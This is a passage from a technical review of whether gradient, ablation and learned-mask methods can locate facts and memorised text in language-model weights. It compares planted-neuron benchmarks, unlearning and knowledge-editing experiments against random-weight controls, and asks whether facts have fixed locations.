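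The advantage of the learned masks is unlikely to be due to chance. Chang and colleagues compared each with integrated gradients in 24 combinations of model, planting and selection size. After correction for the number of tests, Slimming was significantly better in all 24 and Hard Concrete in 23. The conclusions also held with newer sentences and with different random choices of neurons.

Every method found a larger share of the planted neurons when there were only a tenth as many. This may be because the information is more concentrated and so easier to find, or because the test's labels are more accurate. The test counts every trained neuron as a place where the sentence is stored, but when 1 per cent of the model is available, some of those neurons may contribute almost nothing. A method that correctly omits them is scored as having lower recall.

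The design also makes the task a little easier. The planted neurons are spread randomly over the layers, so each layer contains roughly the same percentage of them, and the methods select an equal percentage of neurons from each layer. Recall was lower overall when the methods had to choose the highest-scoring neurons from the whole model. In a real search, nobody knows how the relevant neurons are divided among layers.

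### Deleting text the model already knew

The second test, DEL, uses passages that models memorised in ordinary training, including mailing addresses, poems and Bible verses. The model is given the beginning of a passage and has to predict the rest. Accuracy is the percentage of tokens it predicts correctly when given the correct text before each one. The researchers switch off the neurons selected for a passage, then measure accuracy on that passage, accuracy on the other memorised passages and perplexity on random text. The test can measure specificity but not precision, because it is not known which neurons store the passages.

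The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5 per cent of the neurons in each layer above the lowest. In GPT2-XL, this is about 1,500 neurons in total. The first number in each cell is for the target passage, and the second is the average for the other passages.

| Method | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 / −4.8 | −53.2 / −10.5 | −57.7 / −14.7 |
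| Slimming | −57.8 / −6.4 | −45.1 / −7.0 | −48.7 / −11.3 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 / −4.8 | −25.9 / −2.5 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 / −3.4 | −30.3 / −2.1 | −32.3 / −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 / −4.7 | −25.5 / −6.1 | −26.8 / −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 / −0.5 | −0.3 / −0.3 | −0.2 / −0.2 |

In the random control, removing 1,500 arbitrary neurons hardly affects recall of a memorised passage, so it matters which neurons each method selects. Perplexity on random text never rose by more than 0.6, so removing neurons did not simply break the model.

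Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the learned masks erase more of the target and integrated gradients do less damage elsewhere. Part of that trade-off is a difference in strength, since a method that erases less will usually damage less. It is fairer to compare selections that erase about the same amount. On Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete with 0.1 per cent of the neurons lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other passages, close to the result for integrated gradients with 0.5 per cent. The two methods are also roughly level on GPT2-XL. On Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients did less damage for similar erasure, losing 2.1 points on other passages and 30.3 on the target, while Hard Concrete with 0.1 per cent of neurons lost 3.7 and 29.0. Integrated gradients may therefore be more specific, but the advantage is smaller and less consistent than it appears from the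 table.

The damage to other passages also followed a pattern. Removing the neurons for one address hurt other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Some web pages collect famous quotations from all three, so the model may have learned them together. If the model uses shared neurons for related passages, no method could delete one and leave the rest untouched, and the method's specificity score would be lower because of how the model stores the passages.

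The neurons were also spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, switching off 0.1 per cent of the neurons in each of 47 layers, chosen by their integrated-gradients ranking, erased far more than switching off the same number in a single layer. The exception was layer 1, where switching off neurons erased a lot but also badly damaged other passages.

### Gradients against single ablations

Zero-Out and integrated gradients are the purest examples of the two approaches, and neither was better overall. They recovered about the same share of planted neurons. In the deletion test, Zero-Out erased more from GPT2-XL than integrated gradients did, but less from Pythia-2.8B.

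Zero-Out lost to both learned masks on DEL, even though it measures the exact effect of switching off each neuron and DEL scores methods by switching neurons off. Zero-Out tests neurons one at a time, while DEL removes hundreds together, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the single effects do not reliably predict the joint one. Measuring the single effects exactly is therefore not much better than approximating them. This weakens the idea that ablation is the gold standard and gradients are a substitute that takes less compute.

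They explain the masks' success the same way, saying that masks consider many neurons at once while the other methods consider each one individually. This explanation fits Zero-Out, but it fits integrated gradients less well. Integrated gradients scales all the neurons in a layer together by the same proportion, so it never tests combinations in which some are off and others are on. It also treats each layer separately. Learned masks explore uneven combinations across all layers, which may be why they work better.

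Learned masks, however, can miss neurons that are capable of reproducing the text, because they are trained to find only a small set that is enough to do so. In the example of the two interchangeable neurons, suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each neuron that stays on. The total penalty is 0.2 for keeping both and 0.1 for keeping one, and the output is 1 either way, so the best mask keeps only one. If that neuron were then deleted, the model would still output "Paris". Hard Concrete's good deletion results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, but deleting the neurons it selected lowered accuracy by less than 60 points, so much of each passage survived.

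### Planting in single weights

LACUNA plants information in individual weights, using a method much closer to normal training. The information is invented personal details, such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 fictitious people from an existing collection and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the weights, with no overlap between groups.

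They then continued training two OLMo models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. The personal material took many forms, including encyclopaedia-style articles, forum posts and questions with answers. When an example concerned a person in one group, the program computed the gradient for every weight, then set it to zero outside that group's 5 per cent. Ordinary text updated all the weights. The input embeddings, the normalisation weights and the last two layers never stored personal details. The researchers later trained small added matrices in those last two layers to make the model answer questions.

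Three groups form the forget set and three form the retain set, so 15 per cent of the eligible weights hold what the model should forget. Picking weights at random would therefore give a precision of about 15 per cent. The information could not be planted in a much smaller share of the weights, because with 1 or 2 per cent per group, neither model memorised the details well enough to be usable.

Boglioni and colleagues object to INJ as a model of learning because it trains the chosen weights on only one sentence, whereas a real model learns facts alongside general language. They also object that it works with whole neurons, when information could occupy only some of a neuron's weights. They add that Chang and colleagues did not use their planted models to test unlearning. LACUNA was designed to fill these gaps. It also includes a check that the training leaves no obvious trace, in which a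 classifier for recognising the masked weights scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

### How precisely unlearning methods hit the target

The benchmark scores a method by which weights it changes. Each weight gets a number for how much unlearning moved it, or for how far unlearning reversed the change that planting had made. Precision is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random weight from the forget set's 15 per cent gets a higher number than a random weight from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Where the changes could be scored in several ways, the researchers reported the most favourable one.

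They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit is based on ROME and alters the second feed-forward matrix in a few early-to-middle layers, chosen using earlier causal tracing. MemFlex, described above, uses gradients to select modules. SimNPO does not localise, and trains the model to give the unwanted answers a low probability. For comparison, OracleGrad is given the true location and performs ordinary gradient ascent and descent on only the forget set's weights.

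The second column below shows how many answer tokens about email addresses the 1B model still got right after unlearning. The AUC ranges cover all four kinds of personal detail.

| Method | Tokens still correct, forget / retain (%) | AUC, 1B model | AUC, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 58.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 / 98.0 | 0.500–0.501 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 / 100.0 | 0.515–0.516 | 0.512–0.516 |
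| OracleGrad | 1.6 / 100.0 | 0.913–0.915 | 0.910–0.911 |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses and kept the retain set intact, but the weights it changed were almost unrelated to where the addresses had been planted. This is the clearest demonstration so far that successful forgetting does not show where the information was stored. Altering weights that had no part in storing an address is one of many ways to make a model stop producing it.

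The near-chance scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex are harder to interpret. The planted weights are scattered at random and make up roughly 15 per cent of every large matrix, so choosing one module over another cannot improve the score. A method can beat chance only by changing the right weights inside a module, and neither method tries to pick them out. Boglioni and colleagues checked both methods within the components each method edits and found no improvement. This shows that neither method selects individual weights, but it does not test whether gradients can select modules.

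LACUNA measures how far the weights moved in training, so it doesn't test gradient scores themselves. Under an optimiser such as Adam, the distance a weight moves is a poor guide to the size of its gradient. A weight-times-gradient score might do better than 0.516 on the same models. The most useful missing experiment on this question would be to compute that score, which takes one backward pass, and compare its ranking with the available mask of planted locations.

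### What the oracle gained

OracleGrad's results suggest that knowing the location helps. It erased the email addresses more completely than SimNPO and did much less damage to the 7B model. SimNPO lowered that model's score on MMLU, the general exam, by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of detail erased. OracleGrad changed the score by between −1.5 and +0.7 points.

OracleGrad also made email addresses harder to recover. The researchers trained each unlearned model further on other personal details, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had an address leak at least once in 200 attempts. The count was lowest for OracleGrad and high for MemFlex and AlphaEdit. For phone and licence numbers, though, SimNPO, despite its poor precision, resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did.

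I would be cautious about generalising the oracle result to ordinary models. By construction, the personal details in the retain set are stored in different weights from those in the forget set, so editing only the forget weights can hardly overwrite the retained details. Ordinary models lack this protection. The experiment also has no control that applies the same training to a random set of weights of equal size, so some of the benefit may come from leaving 85 per cent of the eligible weights unchanged, regardless of which ones they are.

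### Planting the text but not the location

The masks and gradients that did well in INJ did less well on text that a model had learned through ordinary training. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) trained models with about 344 million parameters on simple children's stories. The training data included 100 stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 others that appeared once. In a second version, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. The researchers knew which text a model had memorised and how often it had appeared in training, but not which weights stored it.

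They then ran Hard Concrete and integrated gradients with the code from Chang and colleagues, switched off the selected neurons, and measured the loss on the repeated stories and on unseen ones. Both methods were highly effective at removing the random strings but much less effective at removing the natural stories, and removing the stories damaged the model more. Integrated gradients usually did less damage than Hard Concrete, as in DEL.

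This is probably because the model produces a natural story with the same mechanisms it uses for every other story, whereas a random string has nothing in common with normal text and needs mechanisms of its own. Ghosal and colleagues support this with a proof for a simplified network, in which gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose memorising an example requires a correction of size 1. Putting all of it in one new direction adds 1² = 1 to the sum. Spreading it equally over ten directions, nine of which the network already uses for general text, adds only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, plus a small amount because those nine already have nonzero weights. Training therefore tends to store the memory largely in directions that also serve general text. The proof assumes a two-layer linear network whose existing directions are weak, so it illustrates this tendency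 but does not establish it for transformers.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* also planted noise and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's output). It reports that most earlier removal strategies, including Chang and colleagues', trade speed against effectiveness.

### When planting changes the model

Forcing information into a known place can alter how the rest of the model works. In a strict version of this method, Ghosal and colleagues trained one group of neurons, the memory neurons, only on repeated stories and the rest only on all other stories. The model was worse on unseen stories than a normally trained one. Switching off the memory neurons made it worse still, and the extra damage grew as training went on. The other neurons had learned alongside the memory neurons and had come to depend on them.

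So a planted location can be correct and still not be separable. This matters for LACUNA, where ordinary text goes on training every weight, including those that hold personal details. The planted weights must do general work as well, and other weights have adjusted to them. (INJ avoids the problem by freezing everything else, which is one of the ways in which it is unlike real training.)

The method that *Memorization Sinks* is named after tries to avoid this dependence. It reserves 30 per cent of the feed-forward neurons as a pool and assigns each story its own fixed subset, which is active whenever that story appears. Other stories rarely disturb those neurons, so the memory of that story builds up there, while the shared neurons learn what stories have in common. Because any given pool neuron is usually off, the shared neurons do not come to rely on it.

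After training, switching off the whole pool left performance on unseen stories about normal. Loss on the repeated stories rose to about two-thirds of the loss for a model that never memorised them, so a fair amount of the memory was still in the shared neurons, even though the training was designed to put it in the pool. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained mainly on web text, the procedure closed at least half the gap between memorised and unseen stories.

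### How close a planted sentence is to a learned fact

INJ tests the recitation of one sentence from its first token. Chang and colleagues distinguish this from knowledge, which should survive a change of wording. A model that can continue "Gamma variant, also known as" but cannot answer a question about the variant has memorised a string. A method that finds the neurons for that string may not find those for a fact such as the capital of France. The planted sentence is also unusually easy to find, because it has its own set of whole neurons, which have been trained on nothing else since.

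LACUNA's personal details are closer to facts in the sense used here. Each links a person to an attribute and an answer, the training text presents it in many forms, and the tests include paraphrased questions. The way they are stored is less realistic. Details about roughly 200 people share 5 per cent of the eligible weights, which is on the order of 300 million weights in the 7B model. Randomly scattered weights are probably also harder to detect than any pattern natural training produces. If real facts tend to line up with neurons or layers, a method could fail on LACUNA but still be somewhat useful on an ordinary model.

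The two tests therefore err in opposite directions, and a real fact could fall anywhere between them. High recall in INJ shows that masks, gradients and ablations can all detect a strong, compact signal, but not that a real fact such as "Paris" produces one.

Both tests are also unsuitable for weight-dimension perturbation. In INJ, every planted neuron writes to every coordinate of the hidden state, so zeroing one coordinate removes the same small part of every neuron, planted or ordinary. In LACUNA, the random masks spread the planted weights about evenly across the rows and columns of a large matrix. Perturbing dimensions would recover nothing in either test, even if it worked well on information stored in a few coordinates. A fair test would have to plant a fact in the weights of one dimension, train the rest of the model around it, and check whether the perturbation and the gradient identify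 the same coordinate.

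## Do the selected weights make better places to edit or erase a fact?

Editing weights chosen by a gradient or tracing score sometimes works better than editing the same number of random weights, but the advantage is often small and can disappear when researchers train both sets equally hard. The choice of layer matters more reliably, but the best layer is mostly the same for every fact in a model, so finding it does not locate any particular fact. The location of the edit made the clearest difference when researchers asked about the edited fact in another format or retrained the model on related facts.

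As the FiNE comparison showed, a successful edit supports the selection only if the same edit does worse on an equally large random set.

### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Causal tracing looks for the activations that carry a fact through a forward pass. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noised prompt again, but restores the original activation at one token and one layer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

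$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring an activation raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. Restoring a single layer usually has little effect, so researchers restore several adjacent layers together.

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing an individual fact shows which layer to edit for that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, using windows of five feed-forward layers. They then used ROME to replace the answer with a false one, editing a different layer each time, and measured how far the probability of the false answer rose towards 1.

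Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were very slightly harder to rewrite there (correlation −0.13), whereas they should have been easier to rewrite if tracing shows where to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success on its own, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent.

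The 94.7 per cent makes the choice of layer seem to matter more than it did. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the explained variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to explain.

That ceiling cannot account for the whole result, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals. They erased the correct answer, strengthened it, and trained the model to give it even when the subject was noised. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. Causal tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, although there was plenty of room for it to add more. It helped most clearly when the model had to answer from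 a noised subject, a task that closely imitates causal tracing and has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and choosing where to edit it are different problems. Tracing finds activations that carry the fact during the model's normal computation. But every layer adds to the hidden state, so an edit elsewhere can override what those activations contribute. The study covered whole layers and did not test gradient scores.

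### Choosing a layer from gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used gradients to choose the layer instead. These are the same researchers who developed the weight-adjusted gradients described earlier. For each fact, they compute one gradient for the loss on the old answer and another for the loss on the new answer. They take the inner product of the two gradients within each layer, add up the results over a sample of facts, and edit the layer with the highest total:

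$$S_L = \sum_i g_L(\text{question}_i, \text{old answer}_i)\cdot g_L(\text{question}_i, \text{new answer}_i)$$

A large positive product means a small gradient step towards the new answer would also lower the loss on the old one. The score therefore seems to find layers where the two answers depend on the same weights in similar ways, rather than layers where one answer is easy to exchange for the other. Experiments are needed to show whether it picks good places to edit.

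Datta and colleagues used a revised version of ROME to compare edits at the chosen layer with the average of three random layers on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. Each edit changes one matrix of the same size, so the comparison controls for the size of the edited matrix.

| Model | Layer | New answer, original prompt (%) | New answer, reworded prompt (%) | Unrelated answers preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
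| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.39 | 59.16 | 97.01 |
| GPT-2 XL | Chosen by gradients | 98.51 | 81.51 | 95.43 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Random | 95.76 | 81.15 | 98.85 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Chosen by gradients | 96.25 | 89.88 | 99.27 |
| Gemma3-12B | Random | 81.97 | 76.92 | 79.88 |
| Gemma3-12B | Chosen by gradients | 95.35 | 87.96 | 77.36 |

The gradient choice did better on reworded prompts in all three models, by 9 to 22 percentage points. But three random layers are a small sample, and one bad layer could lower their average considerably.

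Gradient methods do not always choose good layers. On GPT-2 XL, SaLEM, an older gradient method for selecting layers, reached 69.10 per cent on the original prompts and preserved 64.05 per cent of unrelated answers, both well below the results for random layers. Causal tracing did better than SaLEM, but the new score beat it on GPT-2 XL by an average of 1.94 per cent on a combined measure and took much less time to compute.

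One fixed layer works almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. Datta and colleagues edited every fact at every layer and recorded the best result. On ZsRE with GPT-2 XL, the average was 100 per cent when each fact had its own best layer and 99.93 per cent when all facts shared one. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a set of biographical passages, at 88.97 against 82.56 per cent. Even these gaps probably exaggerate the benefit of choosing a layer for each fact, because the best of many results is partly due to chance.

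The best layers to edit were also largely the same across datasets, but their depth varied between models. A score that identifies such a layer gives useful information about how the model responds to editing, but it does not show where a particular fact is stored, because it selects the same layer for the capital of France as for facts about footballers.

### Gradients, knockouts and tracing in the same models

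*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared all three kinds of localisation with a sweep of editing sites. Masked diffusion models start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. The main experiments paired two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with ordinary models of similar size.

In both diffusion models, causal tracing identified the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Park and Jo then multiplied each number in a feed-forward output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability and added up the products. This gradient score identified the same region, as did knockout, an ablation that switches off the feed-forward output. Gradients and perturbation therefore gave largely the same results at the scale of layers and token positions.

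To find the best layers to edit, they edited 500 facts in a batch with MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads the change over several adjacent layers. Editing succeeded over a broad range of layers and worked best in the early and middle ones. The best range overlapped with the one from causal tracing but did not match it exactly, so they chose the final editing layers by direct measurement.

The strength of the tracing signal was a poor predictor of how well editing worked. Restoring the best activation recovered 65 to 86 per cent of the lost probability in LLaMA-3-8B, depending on how confident the model was, but only 17 to 31 per cent in LLaDA-8B. Yet editing worked about equally well in the two types of model when the new answer was a single token.

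Edits with longer answers were much less successful in the diffusion models. Park and Jo found that the edit had been optimised only for a completely masked answer, although the model also has to predict the remaining tokens when an answer is partly filled in. Including these intermediate states in the optimisation restored much of the performance without changing where the edit was made. A researcher who saw only the failed edits could easily have blamed their location.

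### The largest gradients against random weights

The strongest result in favour of selecting individual weights comes from Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model from 2021, and 100-token paragraphs from its training data. A paragraph counted as memorised if the model could reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly from the first 50. The model had memorised 442 of the 13,450 paragraphs examined.

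To erase a memorised paragraph, they minimised

$$-\ell(\text{memorised paragraph}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new predictions}, \text{original predictions})$$

The first term of the objective makes the paragraph less likely. The second measures how far the model's predictions on paragraphs it had not memorised have moved from its original predictions. The researchers computed the gradient of this objective, kept the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients, and trained only those weights for ten steps.

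Training only the selected 0.1 per cent of weights erased more of the memorised text than training all the weights, and changed the other paragraphs less. Training a random 0.1 per cent did not work at all. Replacing the memorised text with an alternative continuation was harder than erasing it, and training the selected weights did this about as well as training all of them.

The second term, which is meant to aid retention, does not affect which weights are selected. Before training starts, the new predictions are identical to the original ones, so this term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The initial gradient used to select the weights therefore depends only on the memorised paragraph. The second term can limit damage only during later steps.

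The random control also faces a handicap that follows from simple arithmetic. With Adam's roughly equal steps of size $\eta$, training a set of weights $M$ changes the objective, to first order, by about

$$\eta\sum_{i \in M}|g_i|$$

For a fixed number of weights, choosing those with the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible. If gradients followed a normal distribution, those in the top 0.1 per cent would be about 4.5 times as large on average as those in a random sample. Real gradients are probably more uneven, which would widen the gap. Random weights might therefore need larger steps, or many more of them, to have the same effect.

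The experiment shows that weights with large gradients are efficient to train, which is useful for making a small change quickly. It does not show whether random weights would do as well with more training. It also concerns verbatim paragraphs, not facts.

### Random weights with enough training

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran a test more favourable to random weights. They tried to erase a tenth of the 4,000 questions in TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, from LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. They ranked the feed-forward neurons with each localisation method and trained only the output weights of the top 10 per cent. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

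For each selection of weights, they adjusted the learning rate until the model had forgotten nearly everything in the forget set. They then mixed the original and unlearned weights in steps of 5 per cent, from entirely original to entirely unlearned. This produced a series of models that had forgotten progressively more, so that a method would not look better merely because its training was stronger or weaker.

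They measured memory by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. If it needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest, the strength is 0.8. Plotting retention against forgetting gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off. The table also gives TOFU's forget-quality score when the model has lost 5 per cent of its general usefulness. Values closer to zero are better.

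| Neurons trained | Area, LLaMA / OLMo | Forget quality, LLaMA / OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | −20.37 / −21.10 |
| Random | 0.529 / 0.582 | −14.87 / −14.13 |
| Most active | 0.522 / 0.542 | −16.84 / −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 / 0.508 | −15.97 / −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 / 0.517 | −16.61 / −15.17 |

The random selection did best on every measure, although on LLaMA its lead over WAGLE in area was no larger than the variation between random selections. MemFlex's original tests did not include a random selection as a control.

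Lee and colleagues had to adapt both methods, since MemFlex normally selects modules and WAGLE selects single weights. For WAGLE, they averaged the scores over each neuron's output weights. They also ran WAGLE in its original form, training the top 80 per cent of individual weights, and random weights still did slightly better. That test is weak because a random 80 per cent of weights would include about four-fifths of those WAGLE selected. When they trained only 5 per cent of neurons, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection (0.526 against 0.521) but a worse forget-quality score.

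This result does not directly contradict the one from GPT-Neo. Lee and colleagues did not test plain gradient size, the rule that Stoehr and colleagues used. The fraction of weights also differs greatly, and there are far more ways to change an answer by training a random tenth of the neurons in a large model than by training a random thousandth of the weights in a small one.

The random neurons were also spread evenly over the layers. A scoring method can concentrate its choices in a few layers, and if those are poor places to train, it may do worse than an evenly spread random selection. That might explain part of the random control's lead, but testing this would take another random control that matches the scoring method's number of neurons in each layer.

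### Weak and strong edits to attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how the quality of an edit can change the conclusion about a location. They repeated an experiment that tried to make Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, answer more truthfully. The original method trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then shifts the outputs of those heads in the direction that separates true from false while the model writes an answer.

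Initial results suggested that the location of an edit matters. Wang and Veitch applied the same procedure to 16 random heads and repeated this 16 times. Editing the selected heads gave a much better combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, and a difference this large would be extremely unlikely by chance ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

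But the comparison was biased against the random heads. The procedure calculates each shift from the same activations it uses to select the heads. If a head's activations are similar for true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its calculated shift will be mostly noise. A poor result could therefore be due to a poor shift rather than the head's inability to change the answer.

So they replaced the calculated shifts with trained ones, using pairs of true and false answers to find the best edit for a given set of heads. Editing the selected heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model. Editing random heads, including the ones that had previously failed, often worked just as well.

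Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If only one of these five had been found, its success would have looked like excellent evidence for a "truthfulness head".

The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of reading what the model wrote. The experiment also used probes, not gradients, and tested a general behaviour rather than a fact. But comparisons involving facts need the same control. Anyone comparing two locations should optimise the edit separately for each, or the comparison may only show which location suits a particular editing method.

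### Erasing facts from the weights that learned them

Localisation methods might fail to beat random selection only because they choose the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues removed that possibility by training the facts into weights they had chosen. They first trained all of a model's weights on TOFU's retain set. They then chose a random 10 per cent of the feed-forward neurons and trained only their output weights on the forget set. To erase those facts, they trained either the same neurons, which they call the oracle condition, or a different random 10 per cent.

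Knowing the true location made no detectable difference to unlearning. The experiment tested four unlearning objectives on two models and scored each by area and forget quality, giving 16 comparisons. The oracle did better in nine of them, about as many as expected by chance, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With five runs per condition, the forget-quality scores varied too much to rule out a modest benefit. The areas were more consistent, and the average areas for the two conditions never differed by more than 0.007.

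They also tried an objective that should have favoured the oracle. They trained each feed-forward layer to reproduce its output from before the model learned the forget set, instead of training on the model's answers. Restoring the planted neurons' previous weights would do this perfectly, but training other neurons came about as close.

The small layer from the first section shows how that can happen. On the input (1, 2, 1), neuron A has an activation of 3 and neuron B has one of 1. Suppose planting a fact raises A's second output weight by 0.2, which adds 0.6 to the layer's second output. Lowering B's second output weight by 0.6 cancels this increase on this input but leaves A's weight at its new value.

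The cancellation would fail on an input that activates A but not B. However, a real layer has many more neurons to combine. In LLaMA3.1-8B, a random tenth of the neurons is about 1,400 per layer, and training can adjust them together to cancel the planted change on most relevant prompts.

Boglioni and colleagues seemed to find the opposite with their own oracle, but they had no random control of equal size and stored the details they wanted to retain in separate weights. Knowing where a fact is stored is more useful when those weights hold nothing else worth keeping. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model had already used all its weights to learn the retain set, so the planted neurons also held retained facts.

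Both experiments restrict learning artificially. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to models that learned the facts with all their weights.

### Rewording and relearning

An edit can change the answer to one question but leave the information available through another. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which sport an athlete plays and general facts from the CounterFact benchmark. They gave the main localisation methods the same number of trainable weights.

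They divided factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the hidden state, such as the sport an athlete plays. In the extraction stage, later components use that information to produce the next word. Causal tracing and attribution patching measure effects on the final answer, so they can favour extraction components, which affect it most directly.

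Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers for athletes by training probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, then selecting the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. CounterFact has too many different answers for probing, so they first identified the components that directly raise the correct answer's score, then looked for the feed-forward layers that influence the answer through those components.

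They trained models on sentences to complete, replacing the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones, and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to the new format far better than edits at other locations, making models over 40 per cent more likely to choose the new answer.

A second test retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. Many of the causal-tracing edits had apparently left the true sport in the model, where a little retraining could make it accessible again.

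They report that comparisons with random components and random feed-forward layers lead to the same conclusions. Probes gave similar results, but that evidence is partly circular for the athletes because they had also used probes to choose the layers. The multiple-choice and relearning tests do not have this problem.

The advantage did not appear in every task. For example, when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player, editing worked about equally well at most locations. The relearning test also could not distinguish between locations on CounterFact, because the models relearned almost nothing wherever the edit had been made.

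These results are compatible with the oracle's failure to beat random neurons. Lee and colleagues scattered both the planted and the random neurons over all the layers, so training either set could change both the lookup and extraction stages. Guo and colleagues compared different stages. They also measured whether forgotten answers returned in another format or after retraining, which the oracle experiment did not. Perhaps any well-trained set of neurons can suppress an answer, but only edits to some layers can remove the information behind it.

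Even so, the lookup layers are not specific to one fact. Guo and colleagues found one set of layers for all the athletes in each model, and Datta and colleagues similarly found one good layer for most of the facts they edited. Attribution patching, the gradient method in Guo and colleagues' study, was among the less robust methods. The kind of intermediate step a method targets may therefore matter more than whether it uses gradients or interventions.

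### Locations that move during training

Most of these methods choose the weights once and then train them, which assumes that the same weights will stay important as the model changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Navigating by Old Maps* by tracking circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning. A circuit is a small network of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on a task.

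They measured the effect of each connection by intervening on it, then compared its effect before and after training. The distance between the two circuits is

$$D = \sum_{\text{connections}} \left|I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}}\right|$$

where $I$ is the size of the connection's effect on the output. They repeated the measurement 20 times in each of ten passes through the training data.

Circuits moved considerably, even for tasks the model already performed well. A set of components chosen before training could therefore exclude parts that would have become important if they had been trained. Freezing those parts might protect other abilities, but it could also keep training from reaching a better solution.

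The movement was much greater in attention than in the feed-forward layers. The distance is a sum, and attention has many more separate components, so some of this difference may come from counting more connections. However, feed-forward circuits were also more consistent when Chen and colleagues extracted them from different samples of the same task. They measured this consistency with a rank correlation, which does not grow with the number of connections.

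This makes the problem less serious for facts than for skills such as arithmetic, if the facts depend mainly on feed-forward layers. Chen and colleagues argue that localisation has looked successful largely because researchers have tested it on knowledge editing and unlearning, where the relevant components move least. The length of training should matter too. A selection has much less time to go out of date in the ten steps that Stoehr and colleagues took than in several passes through a forget set, and during a longer run researchers could recompute the gradients and update the selection.

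## Does a fact have a fixed location in the weights?

Researchers who use gradients and those who use perturbation both assume that a model relies on the same limited set of weights for a fact however someone asks about it. This is roughly true for layers, although the layers are largely the same for every fact. For neurons, most of the evidence is against it. The neurons selected often change with the wording of the prompt, and several sets of neurons can each support the same answer. The fact may still have a compact form in coordinates other than neurons.

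### Different wordings, different neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether rewording a prompt changes which neurons integrated gradients selects. They used 27,610 facts from PARAREL, the same collection of paraphrases that Dai and colleagues used. For each wording $i$ of a fact, they found the set $N_i$ of high-scoring neurons. They then gave the fact a consistency score:

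$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons in more than one } N_i}{\text{number of neurons in at least one } N_i}$$

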